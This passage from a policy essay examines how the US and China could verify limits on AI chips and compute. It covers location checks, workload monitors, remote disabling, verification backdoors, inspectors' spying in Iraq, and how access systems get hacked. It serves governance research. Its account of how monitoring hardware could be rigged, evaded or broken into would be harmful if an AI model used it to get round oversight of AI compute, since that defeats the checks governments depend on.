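China partly relented in July 2026. According to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed and why. The total might be under 200,000 chips, which *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) put at less than half of what Chinese companies had requested. The Korean report *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진* (권, 2026) adds that companies could use the chips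 only to train models and would have to run finished models on Chinese chips. All these details come from unnamed sources who spoke to The Information, an American technology publication. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August.

### Was it distrust or industrial policy?

In May 2023, before anyone in Congress had proposed chip tracking, the same Chinese regulator announced that memory chips from the American company Micron had failed a security review, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. China's campaign to make its own semiconductors began even earlier. So the regulator did not need the Chip Security Act as a reason to keep American chips out.

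American policy also gave China a reason to look for other chip suppliers that was unrelated to backdoors. Washington blocked sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. A company that cannot predict whether it will get next year's chips has reason to look elsewhere, even if it is certain that this year's contain no backdoors. Fear of losing supply is a kind of distrust, but verification infrastructure did not cause it, and dropping plans for that infrastructure would not end it.

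The 2026 purchasing rules fit more than one explanation. They cap purchases and require companies to run models on Chinese chips, which guarantees customers for Chinese manufacturers. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng 2026) saw the purchases as temporary relief for a shortage of training capacity, with self-sufficiency still the aim. The rules would also suit a government that feared chips could be disabled remotely. Disabling the chips a company uses for training would delay its work, whereas disabling the chips that run its models would cut off service to every hospital and bank that uses them.

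In the inequality above, the shortage raised b, and the government then accepted a risk it had previously refused. It probably would not have let its leading AI companies train on the H200 if it had thought sabotage was likely. Most plausibly, the tracking proposals gave Chinese officials a respectable argument for a policy they mostly wanted anyway, and perhaps an occasion to adopt it. Outsiders cannot measure how much the argument affected the decision.

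The distrust term d in the earlier model concerns a lost agreement, not lost chip sales. Xiao (2026) recalls in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI less than ten months after the summons. The dispute over the H20 evidently did not prevent that. However, a dialogue does not involve putting a device in anyone's computers, and the suspicion may return in full when somebody proposes one. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, mentions a recent op-ed in Chinese state media claiming that the United States had conflated AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

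The earlier model assumed that research and prototypes alarm a rival much less than shipped chips do. But the summons came when location checks and kill switches for exported chips were still proposals. The first thing the regulator cited, however, was a call from lawmakers to make certain functions mandatory in exported chips. It might not have objected to research that no government planned to impose on anyone.

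### Fewer American chips to verify

Whatever its reason, China's move to its own chips means that verification functions in American chips will cover less of its computing power. In the earlier example, a function in every new chip covered seven-eighths of all computing power after three years. Suppose instead that only American chips have the function, and that they supply a tenth of the computing power China adds. If China's stock still doubles each year, the function covers less than 9% of it after three years and can never cover more than 10%.

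An American location check would also miss most of the data centres inside China. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that ByteDance and Tencent each had American permission for up to about 100,000 H200s, but that most of those chips must stay outside mainland China. The check would therefore work best on Chinese companies' chips in third countries.

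Beijing's fear of foreign control applies to location verification, workload verification and remote disabling whenever the function is part of an American chip. Chinese manufacturers could remove that fear by building equivalent functions into their own chips. Washington would then worry, because the country under inspection would have made the equipment used to check its compliance.

### Could the two sides build it together?

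A state whose data centres are being checked therefore fears that a verification device made by its rival may overreach, such as by spying or shutting things down. The state doing the checking fears that a device made by the checked state may report compliance when there is none. A device that one side designs alone will raise one of these fears at any data centre. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a workable pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, and does not need trust. That may be right about trust between governments, but both would have to trust the same instruments, and joint work is the most direct way to build that trust.

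*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks of cooperation in four fields: verification mechanisms, shared protocols, shared research infrastructure, and tests of what AI models can do. For each, it considers whether cooperation would advance dangerous AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or create an opportunity for sabotage. It finds cooperation easier on verification and protocols than in the other two fields.

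The reasoning for verification is that most of it confirms a claim someone has already made. A method for proving how much computing power a training run used does not help anyone train a better model. One exception is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets a specification and might reveal properties of a model that its developers did not know about.

Protecting secrets is a bigger problem. Engineers who design a function for the inside of a chip need detailed knowledge of that chip, and inspectors in a data centre may notice how its owner protects it. Bucknall and colleagues point out that devices which work independently of the chip could avoid some of these disclosures. They also use the Open Skies Treaty as a model. Under that treaty, countries let each other fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory. The aircraft carried only certified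 sensors of a fixed resolution, and the country being observed could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own aircraft instead.

One partner could sabotage the shared design by hiding a "verification backdoor" in it, which would let that partner pretend to comply. The proposed remedy is to develop everything in the open and pay outsiders large rewards for finding flaws. This would work better for software and published circuit designs than for finished chips, because a factory can add something that is not in the published design.

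The ranking is based more on argument than on experience, and it covers research rather than installation. Supporters of joint work usually draw their practical examples from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to measure an explosion and did not ratify the treaty. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from both countries measured one explosion in Nevada and another in Kazakhstan, using both seismometers and an American method based on a cable beside the bomb. The treaty came into force in 1990.

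The experiment shows that rivals can settle a technical dispute by testing instruments on each other's territory. It is weaker evidence for starting before an agreement, because the two sides had already agreed on the limit in writing and both leaders wanted to complete the agreement. An earlier case is closer to the present situation: in 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences for American scientists to set up seismometers near the Soviet test site. No agreement between the two governments required this, and it showed that the Soviet government would tolerate foreign instruments deep inside the country.

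Twelve scholars from the United States, Britain and China have now begun something similar in a joint study, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that organises dialogues between Western and Chinese scientists, published it on 24 November 2026. The study draws lessons from past cooperation and discusses how to turn broad goals for AI governance into concrete claims that someone can check. It also covers three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and what would lead both sides to trust research on verification.

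Turning a goal into a checkable claim matters for distrust because it narrows what an inspection can justify collecting. "No reckless development" could justify almost any inspection, whereas "no training run in this building exceeded an agreed number of operations" needs one measurement, and the owner can ask why a device collects anything else. Shih and colleagues write that the verification mechanisms differ in maturity, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and contact with officials and industry. They still want the work to begin in advance, to prepare for more capable AI systems that may need more ambitious measures.

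It is easier for twelve scholars to agree on a text than for two security ministries to agree on the design of a circuit. Some of the scholars also knew the subject and each other well already, including Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann, who both worked on the 2025 analysis. Still, a Chinese official who wonders whether verification is an American trap can now read an account of it that Chinese scholars helped to write.

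### Alone, in parallel or jointly

Preparation by one state need not be threatening. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* recommends Project Vela, an American programme begun in 1959 to detect nuclear explosions, as one model. Vela used seismographs and satellites, and did not require instruments inside Soviet weapons. A state can also share its own work. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

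The effect on trust depends mostly on whether a state prepares to check others or to let others check it. If Washington put connection monitors in an American data centre and invited Chinese engineers to attack them, it would risk some secrets but give China nothing new to fear. The Chip Security Act would prepare the United States to check others, since the June text exempts chips inside the country. The United States can therefore work alone on inspectors, meters and proofs about American computers with little damage to trust, but shipping chips with even an inactive verification feature to foreign buyers would do more damage.

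In parallel preparation, each country does its own work and shares some of what it learns. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, favour this approach for the official dialogue, with a modest exchange of technical practices, no negotiation, and no discussion of export controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a similar idea, "AI safety in parallel", in which countries share limited information about emerging threats and ways to detect dangerous capabilities. Neither country has to show the other its chip designs, and work continues if relations worsen.

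Parallel work by Chinese and American institutions has already produced reports on AI terminology. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (2026) reports that it and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI since October 2019, and that each has published three of these reports. Despite the talks, the two governments went two years without an official dialogue. But the reports could still help, because negotiators will need a common definition of a training run before they can limit one.

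There are also signs that the two countries' experts want compatible things. Dong Ting, a scholar at the same Tsinghua centre, calls for tamper-evident records of which model a system ran, which is a form of workload verification. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong notes that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the model's weights (the numbers it consists of) or its data. Congress has instead put its effort into location checks, which Chinese regulators have attacked by name. Keeping export controls out of the talks will be difficult if the American example of verification is an export control.

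To remove the fear that the other side's instrument is rigged to give false readings, engineers from both countries have to examine the same device, not just work in parallel. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use the dialogue to prepare verification measures. In one simple procedure, each side makes a large batch of meters and lets the other choose sixty at random to take apart. If one in twenty had a hidden alteration, the sixty would include at least one altered meter about 95% of the time. This helps only if the engineers can recognise an alteration, which is much more likely with a power meter than with an AI chip.

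Joint work also depends more on politics. Kimmel writes that past talks have turned into airings of grievances or been disrupted by unrelated disputes. Critics quoted in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* expect Beijing to use talks as cover for complaints about export controls. American law is a further obstacle, because most verification designs rely on cryptography and the Commerce Department controls exports of encryption software. Published research is generally exempt from those rules, which is another reason to develop the designs in the open.

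All this takes time. In the earlier example, anything that took up to three years could still be ready, so a meter that one country could develop and install in two years could be a joint project even if that added a year. A chip that takes three years leaves no time for a joint project, so its designers would have to start on their own, publish as they go, and decide whether to ship it only after engineers on the other side have had a chance to break it.

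## How much would verification let governments see?

Even a device that Chinese and American engineers design together lets someone see into a data centre. Foreign inspectors might use it to learn military or commercial secrets, a government might use it to watch its own citizens' computing, and outsiders might break into it. Most of the dispute is about workload verification, because it checks what chips are doing. Remote disabling reveals almost nothing to whoever controls it, and location verification shows only where chips are.

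### Spies among the inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. Its cameras eventually covered more than 300 Iraqi arms installations and research sites. *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999), a Washington Post article, reported that American intelligence agencies had used this system for their own purposes.

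At first, inspectors drove out from Baghdad to collect the cameras' tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. According to Gellman, the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas in the stations to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. They did not tell UNSCOM, which had no use for such messages.

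The United States ran a separate eavesdropping operation that did help the inspections. It picked up the radio messages Iraqis used to organise hiding weapons, and UNSCOM's leaders knew about it. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* notes that the US government confirmed that operation but refused to comment on the hidden antennas. The evidence for the antennas comes from documents and unnamed officials. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM at the time, doubted the story because Iraqi technicians constantly took the relay stations apart and should have noticed anything odd. If the story is true, a host can regularly dismantle foreign equipment and still miss what is hidden in it.

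Officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control. They went ahead because they thought discovery unlikely and the stakes high. They also wanted a source of their own, in case the UN body stopped operating as it had.

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off concerns how much monitoring must reveal to work. Spies learned much more than that through the relay stations, because they exploited the inspectors' access to the country and did not need the inspection pictures. Even a power meter that reports only a single number could be used for spying if the other side's technicians could hide something in its casing. That risk begins when foreign people or equipment first enter a working data centre, which could be as early as a joint trial of prototypes. A hidden transmitter would be harder to disguise in a meter that stores its readings until an inspector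 collects them than in one that sends them live, but storing the readings also delays any warning of cheating.

UNSCOM depended on governments for equipment and experts, and an AI inspectorate probably would too. *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999) reports that in March 1998 the commission adopted an American eavesdropping system so secret that only a few Americans, Britons, Australians and New Zealanders had full access to it. A former CIA official said that sharing the information with the French, Chinese and Russians would have made it useless. But tighter restrictions on access also made it harder to deny that UNSCOM served the United States.

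The spying was only one reason the inspections ended. Iraq had already stopped cooperating, and the inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed the country. News of the spying came out over the following months and made it harder for inspectors to return. They did not go back until November 2002. Four months later the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over stocks of weapons that turned out not to exist, so both sides would have gained from inspections they could trust.

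In March 1999 a UN panel on Iraqi disarmament recommended hiring inspectors as UN employees wherever possible, instead of borrowing them from governments. The advice reflected the reports of spying, but Springer notes that the same panel wanted monitoring to be, if anything, more intrusive. UNSCOM's successor adopted the staffing rule. The same rule would help an AI inspectorate, though an employee can still work secretly for a government.

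A State Department spokesman argued at the time that Iraq was no precedent, because other arms control arrangements are voluntary. That is partly right, since Iraq had lost a war and could not inspect anyone in return, whereas China could expel American inspectors and search American devices as thoroughly as the United States searched Chinese ones. But each government would have at least as strong a motive to spy on its main rival's AI data centres as the United States had to listen to Iraqi troops.

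Companies have secrets of their own to protect. An inspector visiting a data centre can see how many chips it has, how they are connected and how they are cooled, even without access to any model. Some proposals go further and make commercial disclosure a goal. Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a US–China slowdown, companies would have to publish their research. The project's *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* accepts that this would cut AI companies' profits dramatically. More careful inspectors would not satisfy a company that objects to losing its secrets under Plan A, because the policy itself requires the disclosure.

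### Could a list of data centres become a target list?

The inspections in Iraq also gave the United States information about what to bomb. UNSCOM's inspectors compiled a folder of information on each building they wanted to search. *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* (Arkin, 1999) reported that these folders became the basis for the folders that pilots and missile crews used in December 1998. By Arkin's count, only 13 of the 100 targets were facilities for chemical or biological weapons or ballistic missiles. Another 49 belonged to the regime, including palaces, secret police and the units that guarded Saddam Hussein. The inspectors had studied those units for their role in hiding the weapons.

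Data centres are now targets in war. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls these strikes the first use of physical force against public cloud computing. By August, Iran and the United States had between them attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf region, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards had also published a list of 29 technology sites they planned to strike. On 30 November, a senior Iranian official again threatened American-linked data centres in the region, Cook (2026) reported in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*.

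Iran did not need a verification register to do any of this. A large data centre is as big as several warehouses, and its address is rarely secret. A ping locates a chip only to within tens of kilometres, so it would add nothing.

It is much harder to find out what a building is used for. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military used the data centres it hit. A Berkeley professor told CNN that data centres are not labelled to show that they hold military data. Cloud companies do not publish lists of their customers or reveal where each customer's work runs, and the work can move to another site.

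Verification records could supply that missing information. A declaration of how many chips each site holds would let a military planner rank the sites by importance. Workload records might show which building was training a country's best model, and an attacker could then do great damage with one strike. So workload verification adds more to this danger than location verification does, although workload records would also help an attacker avoid computers used by hospitals and banks.

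The risk begins when a government hands over its declaration, which may happen before any device is switched on. It also outlasts the agreement, since the rival keeps its copy. India and Pakistan have long accepted a similar risk. Under an agreement signed in 1988, they promise not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992, even though they have fought several times since. An AI agreement could also include a promise not to attack the declared facilities, which a register compiled by one country alone for export control does not.

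### Is chip regulation a surveillance state?

Plan A also set off the main dispute of 2026 about governments watching their own citizens. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, so critics treated it as a proposal for real laws, and several called its chip rules Orwellian.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended the rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Alexander, 2026). The rules would require chip factories, the companies that buy the chips and the data centres that house them to register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips. Any data centre that trained models would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, and be able to prove that it was running the code it claimed to run.

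Alexander, who is also a doctor, compares this with American rules for potentially addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. The factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and pharmacies enter each sale in a database that doctors can consult. The rules annoy doctors and patients, who fill in forms, miss prescriptions and sometimes face serious shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and people who have nothing to do with these medicines hardly notice the system. He argues that chip factories should be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and they belong to bigger companies.

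He estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to about the 95th percentile of American industries for how annoying its regulation is. This is a rough blend of guesses: his own (40th to 75th), one from a chip expert he consulted (20th to 95th), and one from the AI model Claude Fable (60th to 97th). He expects chip prices to rise by perhaps a few per cent.

These numbers measure the burden on companies, not how much a government can see. A state can regulate slaughterhouses heavily and still learn little about the people who eat meat. The comparison with medicines works well for registering and locating chips, since a register shows which company owns them but not what its customers do. It works less well for workload verification, because data centres process other people's words, which verification could expose.

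How much the government sees depends on the rule it is enforcing. To check a limit on the size of training runs, it needs to know how many operations each run used, and customers' conversations are irrelevant. To check a limit on the use of AI for AI research, somebody has to distinguish a model designing its successor from one helping a student with homework. That may require looking at what people ask the model and how it answers.

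Plan A would put optical taps, which copy the signals in fibre cables, on the data centres where AI models run. The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn objects in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that governments could then easily read almost anything that passes through an AI model. If businesses and political campaigns come to rely on AI for most of their thinking, as the plan's designers expect, that would include nearly everything important. 1a3orn asks whether such universal oversight has ever been justified.

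The plan protects consumers through "zero data retention", which means an AI company does not store what they type. But 1a3orn notes that the plan caps how much computing can work this way. Measured in Nvidia H100 chips, the cap is 100,000 for full zero retention, 100 million for a weaker, probabilistic version, and 100 billion for computing with neither protection. If every cap were reached, about 99.9% of the computing power would lack even the weaker protection. One of the plan's designers replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share were private. The caps are a fault in the published proposal, but its designers are willing to fix it.

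Governments might also adopt the taps but drop the privacy rules, and this problem is harder to fix. 1a3orn calls the rules "completely detachable" because Plan A has elaborate ways to stop a country from leaving the deal but none to stop it from storing conversations. A commenter on the essay adds that the governments negotiating the deal would themselves gain from removing the protection, and asks why China would sign a version that includes it. Plan A's designer conceded that this could happen, but said the same objection applies to every other plan and that Plan A at least spreads advanced AI among more companies and countries.

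Séb Krier, an AI policy researcher who once worked for the British government, makes the related criticism that the verification system is designed "to detect defection from the plan, rather than prevent abuse". The AI Futures Project answers that the US government can already see into data centres if it wants to, and that the taps would spread power by letting the public and foreign governments see the same things.

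Public scrutiny would work well for the code that trains AI models, where it would check both companies and governments. It would work poorly for customers' conversations, which nobody wants the public or a foreign government to read, and the same tap could carry both. A permanent tap would also be more convenient for governments than their existing powers. An agency that wants a company's records now has to send an order, which takes time, leaves a record and gives the company a chance to go to court. With a tap, the agency could look at everyone with little extra effort.

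Alexander also argues that people already live with more surveillance than Plan A would add. In January 2026, the Trump administration required chipmakers to check the identity of their customers and their customers' customers, and few people noticed. Banks report suspicious payments. Before a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the police about the killer's conversations with ChatGPT. These examples show that some critics are inconsistent, but not that what Plan A would add is harmless. The chip rules are a precedent only for identifying who buys chips.

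His medical comparison also gives a reason for concern, because a more powerful authority can get around a database's safeguards. When Oregon created its database of controlled prescriptions, state law required police to get a court order before searching it. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that the Drug Enforcement Administration could use its own subpoena instead, because federal law overrode the state's rule.

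### Locked hardware and later expansion

Jai Vipra made the case against hardware-enabled mechanisms two years before Plan A. Vipra's *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, published in *St Antony's International Review*, warns of function creep, in which a technology or law spreads beyond its original purpose. Vipra's example is facial recognition, which police may acquire to find missing children and soon use for mass surveillance. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which was once optional, is a milder case of function creep.

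Vipra also objects to locked hardware. Operating licences would let a chip's maker or the US government decide how the owner may use the chip, much as digital locks on films and music tie customers to one seller. That could hurt new AI companies and academic researchers, even if no government spied on anyone. A further argument is that if the United States imposes these functions alone, nobody can confirm that it isn't also making unmonitored chips for itself. And if China responds by building its own chips, the controls fail in their main purpose while governments and companies elsewhere keep their new powers.

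The objection to locked hardware applies to any operating licence from the day the chips ship, but not to a power meter or a chip that only signs statements about its work when the owner asks. Function creep is a prediction, and its likelihood depends on what else the same equipment could do. Using a ping to read conversations would require different software, while using a tap that already carries readable text would require only a new policy.

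Plan A covers only AI chips, though many owners of home computers fear that their machines would be next. Alexander notes that one such chip, the H100, costs about $40,000, so ordinary laptops don't contain them. It would also be hard to train a leading model on ordinary machines. This would take an estimated 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers linked together, and the largest decentralised training run so far reached about 0.1% of the scale of leading models.

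But Alexander also reports that if production of consumer hardware were on course to reach about twice its current level, governments might tax it under the plan or have the chips redesigned so that they could not train AI. He suggests that governments may be able to skip this if AI does not cause explosive economic growth. Yet by his own figures, ordinary growth would reach that level in the mid-2030s, and the plan runs to 2040. The proposal itself therefore allows for restrictions on home computers, and they are quite likely to be triggered. The plan has no provision for officials to search those computers, so fears of searches concern something that might follow from it.

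The proposal also bans new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Alexander accepts that this is a real loss of freedom, but says it isn't surveillance because companies would simply stop releasing the models. The ban still matters for surveillance, because a person who runs a model at home leaves no trace in a data centre. If the best models run only in data centres with taps, that person has to choose between privacy and model quality.

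*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting a secure processor beside each AI chip to enforce rules that the parties agree on. The paper concedes that these processors could in principle make mass surveillance more efficient, but says a determined government could get much the same result by selling chips only to licensed cloud companies and ordering them to watch their customers. It suggests legal or even constitutional limits on what the rules may cover, and updates that work only if several parties sign them. The signatures would stop one government from changing the rules against the others' wishes, but would not protect citizens if all the signatories wanted to watch them.

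Research and prototypes run on test data, so they show a government nothing about its citizens. Citizens are exposed only once the equipment handles real customers' work. Alexander expects nobody to adopt Plan A's rules before 2028 or 2029, and recommends only low-risk, reversible steps until then. Installing taps early would not be such a step, even if everyone promised to leave them off.

### Breaking into the access

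A 1994 law requires American telephone companies to design their networks so that police with a court order can listen to calls. In 2024, investigators found that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several of these companies. Opponents of built-in police access often cite the case as proof that spies will exploit it too.

The official account is more limited. In a joint statement that November, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, said the hackers had stolen records of customers' calls and compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied "certain information" that was subject to law enforcement requests under court orders. That information alone could be valuable to Beijing, because it might reveal whom the American authorities were investigating. But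 the agencies did not say that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems or controlled them.

An Associated Press report in Fortune (2024) adds that the stolen material suggested the Salt Typhoon hackers were trying to reach foreign-intelligence surveillance programmes. By December, however, officials thought the hackers had the broader aim of getting deep into the telephone system and gaining wide access to Americans' information. The officials did not know how many victims there were or whether the hackers still had access. So Salt Typhoon shows that a capable state can steal the records that lawful access creates, but it is weaker evidence that lawful access caused the break-in.

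An inactive feature can be dangerous before its owner or any government has decided to switch it on. In 2004 and 2005, intruders listened to about a hundred mobile phones on Vodafone's network in Greece, including the prime minister's. They used interception functions that had arrived in a software upgrade from Ericsson, the equipment maker. Vodafone had not bought the system for operating those functions and was not using them.

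For functions inside AI chips, break-ins are therefore a concern as soon as the chips ship. The damage would depend on the function. Someone who broke into a location register would learn where chips were and who owned them. Someone with a stolen licence key could halt data centres, and an intruder in a workload monitor might get access to customers' conversations or a company's models. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that their secure processor would give attackers another target, one designed to have extensive access to the AI chip. They argue that its sealed case and encryption would also block some attacks that work on today's chips. Outsiders could test prototypes to see whether security would improve overall.

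Sharing control between two governments makes a signing key harder to steal but makes records more likely to leak. Suppose that each government has a 2% chance every year of losing what it holds to hackers (an invented rate), and that the break-ins are independent. If both keep a full copy of a register of data centres, the chance that at least one copy leaks within ten years is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If instead each holds half of a signing key, and a thief needs both halves, the chance that the key is stolen in that time is (1 − 0.98¹⁰)², or about 3%, assuming nobody replaces it. A government can replace a stolen key, but a leaked list of data centres stays useful for as long as the buildings stand.

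Governments may also be slow to repair the access they have required. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the US government was warned four years ago that weaknesses in the telephone networks had created a "perilous" situation. After the hacks, the Federal Communications Commission adopted new safeguards, then rolled them back. *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in September 2026 senators from both parties proposed replacing them with a voluntary framework that includes independent certification.

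## Would early building fix poor designs in place?

If governments install verification infrastructure early, its mistakes could last for decades. The wiretap access that Congress required in 1994 was still part of American telephone networks thirty years later. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem, later named Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

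Collingridge expected forecasts to fail, so he recommended technologies whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to correct, rather than waiting for better forecasts.

### How a first design becomes permanent

Chips are expensive, so owners keep them for years. The largest American cloud companies depreciate their servers over about five or six years, and a flaw in a chip's circuits remains for the life of the chip.

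Suppliers and standards also develop around the first system that works. In the early 1950s the US Navy favoured reactors cooled by ordinary water because they suited submarines. American companies learned to build them, and an early power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, used the same type. These reactors came to dominate civil nuclear power. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that this early lead explains much of their success, and that they may not have been the best choice.

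Research on workload verification is already converging on one approach. Plan A relies on network taps and on recomputation, in which a second machine reruns a sample of the work to check whether the results match. The engineering firm Amodo Design is building a pilot of the same combination. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes it too, to establish consensus among researchers or expose their disagreements. Consensus lets engineers share parts and tests, but it could leave governments with only one design to buy. Amodo Design would like many more teams to build their own designs.

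Rules can also fix a design in place, because lawmakers and diplomats tend to set limits on quantities that existing instruments can measure. Once a treaty limits one of those quantities, switching to an instrument that measures something else requires renegotiating the treaty.

### How long would a flawed chip matter?

If AI computing capacity doubles each year, as in the earlier example, and nobody retires any chips, today's chips will make up half of all capacity after one year and an eighth after three. This growth weakens the claim that flaws last, provided manufacturers stop shipping the flawed design. But it equally weakens the claim that waiting leaves most chips unequipped, since the chips sold during the wait also soon become a minority of capacity.

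Suppose a sound design will be ready in two years. If manufacturers ship nothing until then, half of all capacity will have the sound function after three years, and half will have no function. If they ship a flawed version now and the sound one in two years, half will still have the sound function after three years, but three-eighths will have the flawed one and an eighth will have none. Shipping early gives a flawed function to chips that would otherwise have had none, and does not change how many chips have the sound one.

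So the choice depends on whether a flawed function is better than none. A location check that a skilled smuggler can fool is probably better than nothing, because it still catches careless ones. But the chip's owner, at least, would be better off with no operating licence than with one whose key thieves can steal.

Capacity is growing faster than this example assumes. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) cites a forecast of tenfold growth in two years, or about 3.2 times a year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a lower estimate of about 2.5 times a year for growth in the computing power of newly sold chips. If total capacity grows at that rate, today's chips will make up 40% of it after one year, 16% after two and about 6% after three.

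Early shipping might also change when the sound design arrives. Experience with real chips could speed it up, or suppliers who have invested in the old design could delay it. The table shows the share of capacity in each condition after three years, using Epoch AI's growth rate.

| What manufacturers do | No function | Flawed function | Sound function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship nothing until the sound design is ready in year 2 | 40% | 0% | 60% |
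| Ship the flawed design now and the sound one from year 2 | 6% | 34% | 60% |
| Ship the flawed design now; experience brings the sound one forward to year 1 | 6% | 10% | 84% |
| Ship the flawed design now; vested interests delay the sound one to year 3 | 6% | 94% | 0% |

At this rate of growth, old chips are a smaller problem than new chips that still use the old design. Delaying the redesign by a year raises the flawed share from about a third to nearly all.

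Percentages of world capacity can be misleading, though, because the old chips remain as powerful as before and the flaw would be unevenly spread. If the data centre in Malaysia buys chips once and cannot afford to replace them, all of its capacity will still have the flaw.

Some early work avoids this problem. Barnett and colleagues want international tracking of AI chips to begin soon, because delay will make it harder. They judged in 2025 that there was no technical obstacle to following shipments through manufacturers and inspecting data centres. Both methods can locate chips without adding anything to them, and an inspectorate can correct a poorly designed reporting form more easily than a poorly designed circuit.

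### Could the rules measure the wrong thing?

The best-known limits on AI concern training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 American executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

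Training compute is a popular measure partly because it is easy to define. Scher and Thiergart used it as a stand-in for risk in their study of verification. They thought an ideal agreement might instead require a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, but found the science of AI safety too undeveloped to say how anyone would check one. Barnett and colleagues likewise found that compute thresholds were ready to use, while measurable thresholds for what a model can do still needed significant work.

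Better algorithms weaken a fixed limit. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every h months, then after m months a limit of C operations permits what would originally have taken

C × 2^(m/h).

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a computing limit set today would, in three years, allow models that now take about 23 times the limit to train. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to watch smaller and smaller data centres. Scher and Thiergart already worry that someone might cheat by linking several groups of about 5,000 chips for one large training run.

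A further weakness is that more of a model's ability now comes from post-training, the stage after its main training that teaches it to reason and carry out tasks. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5 despite using less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to OpenAI's greater effort on post-training. Epoch AI expected the next generation to use more compute again, so training size still matters.

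A limit on the size of a model's original training also does not cover inference, the computing used to run the finished model. The agents in Anthropic's 2026 experiment did their research through inference. Epoch AI estimates in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than its stock of chips, largely because newer chips are better at running them. Barnett and colleagues treat restrictions on training, post-training and inference as separate capacities, and note that limits on training become less relevant if dangerous systems already exist.

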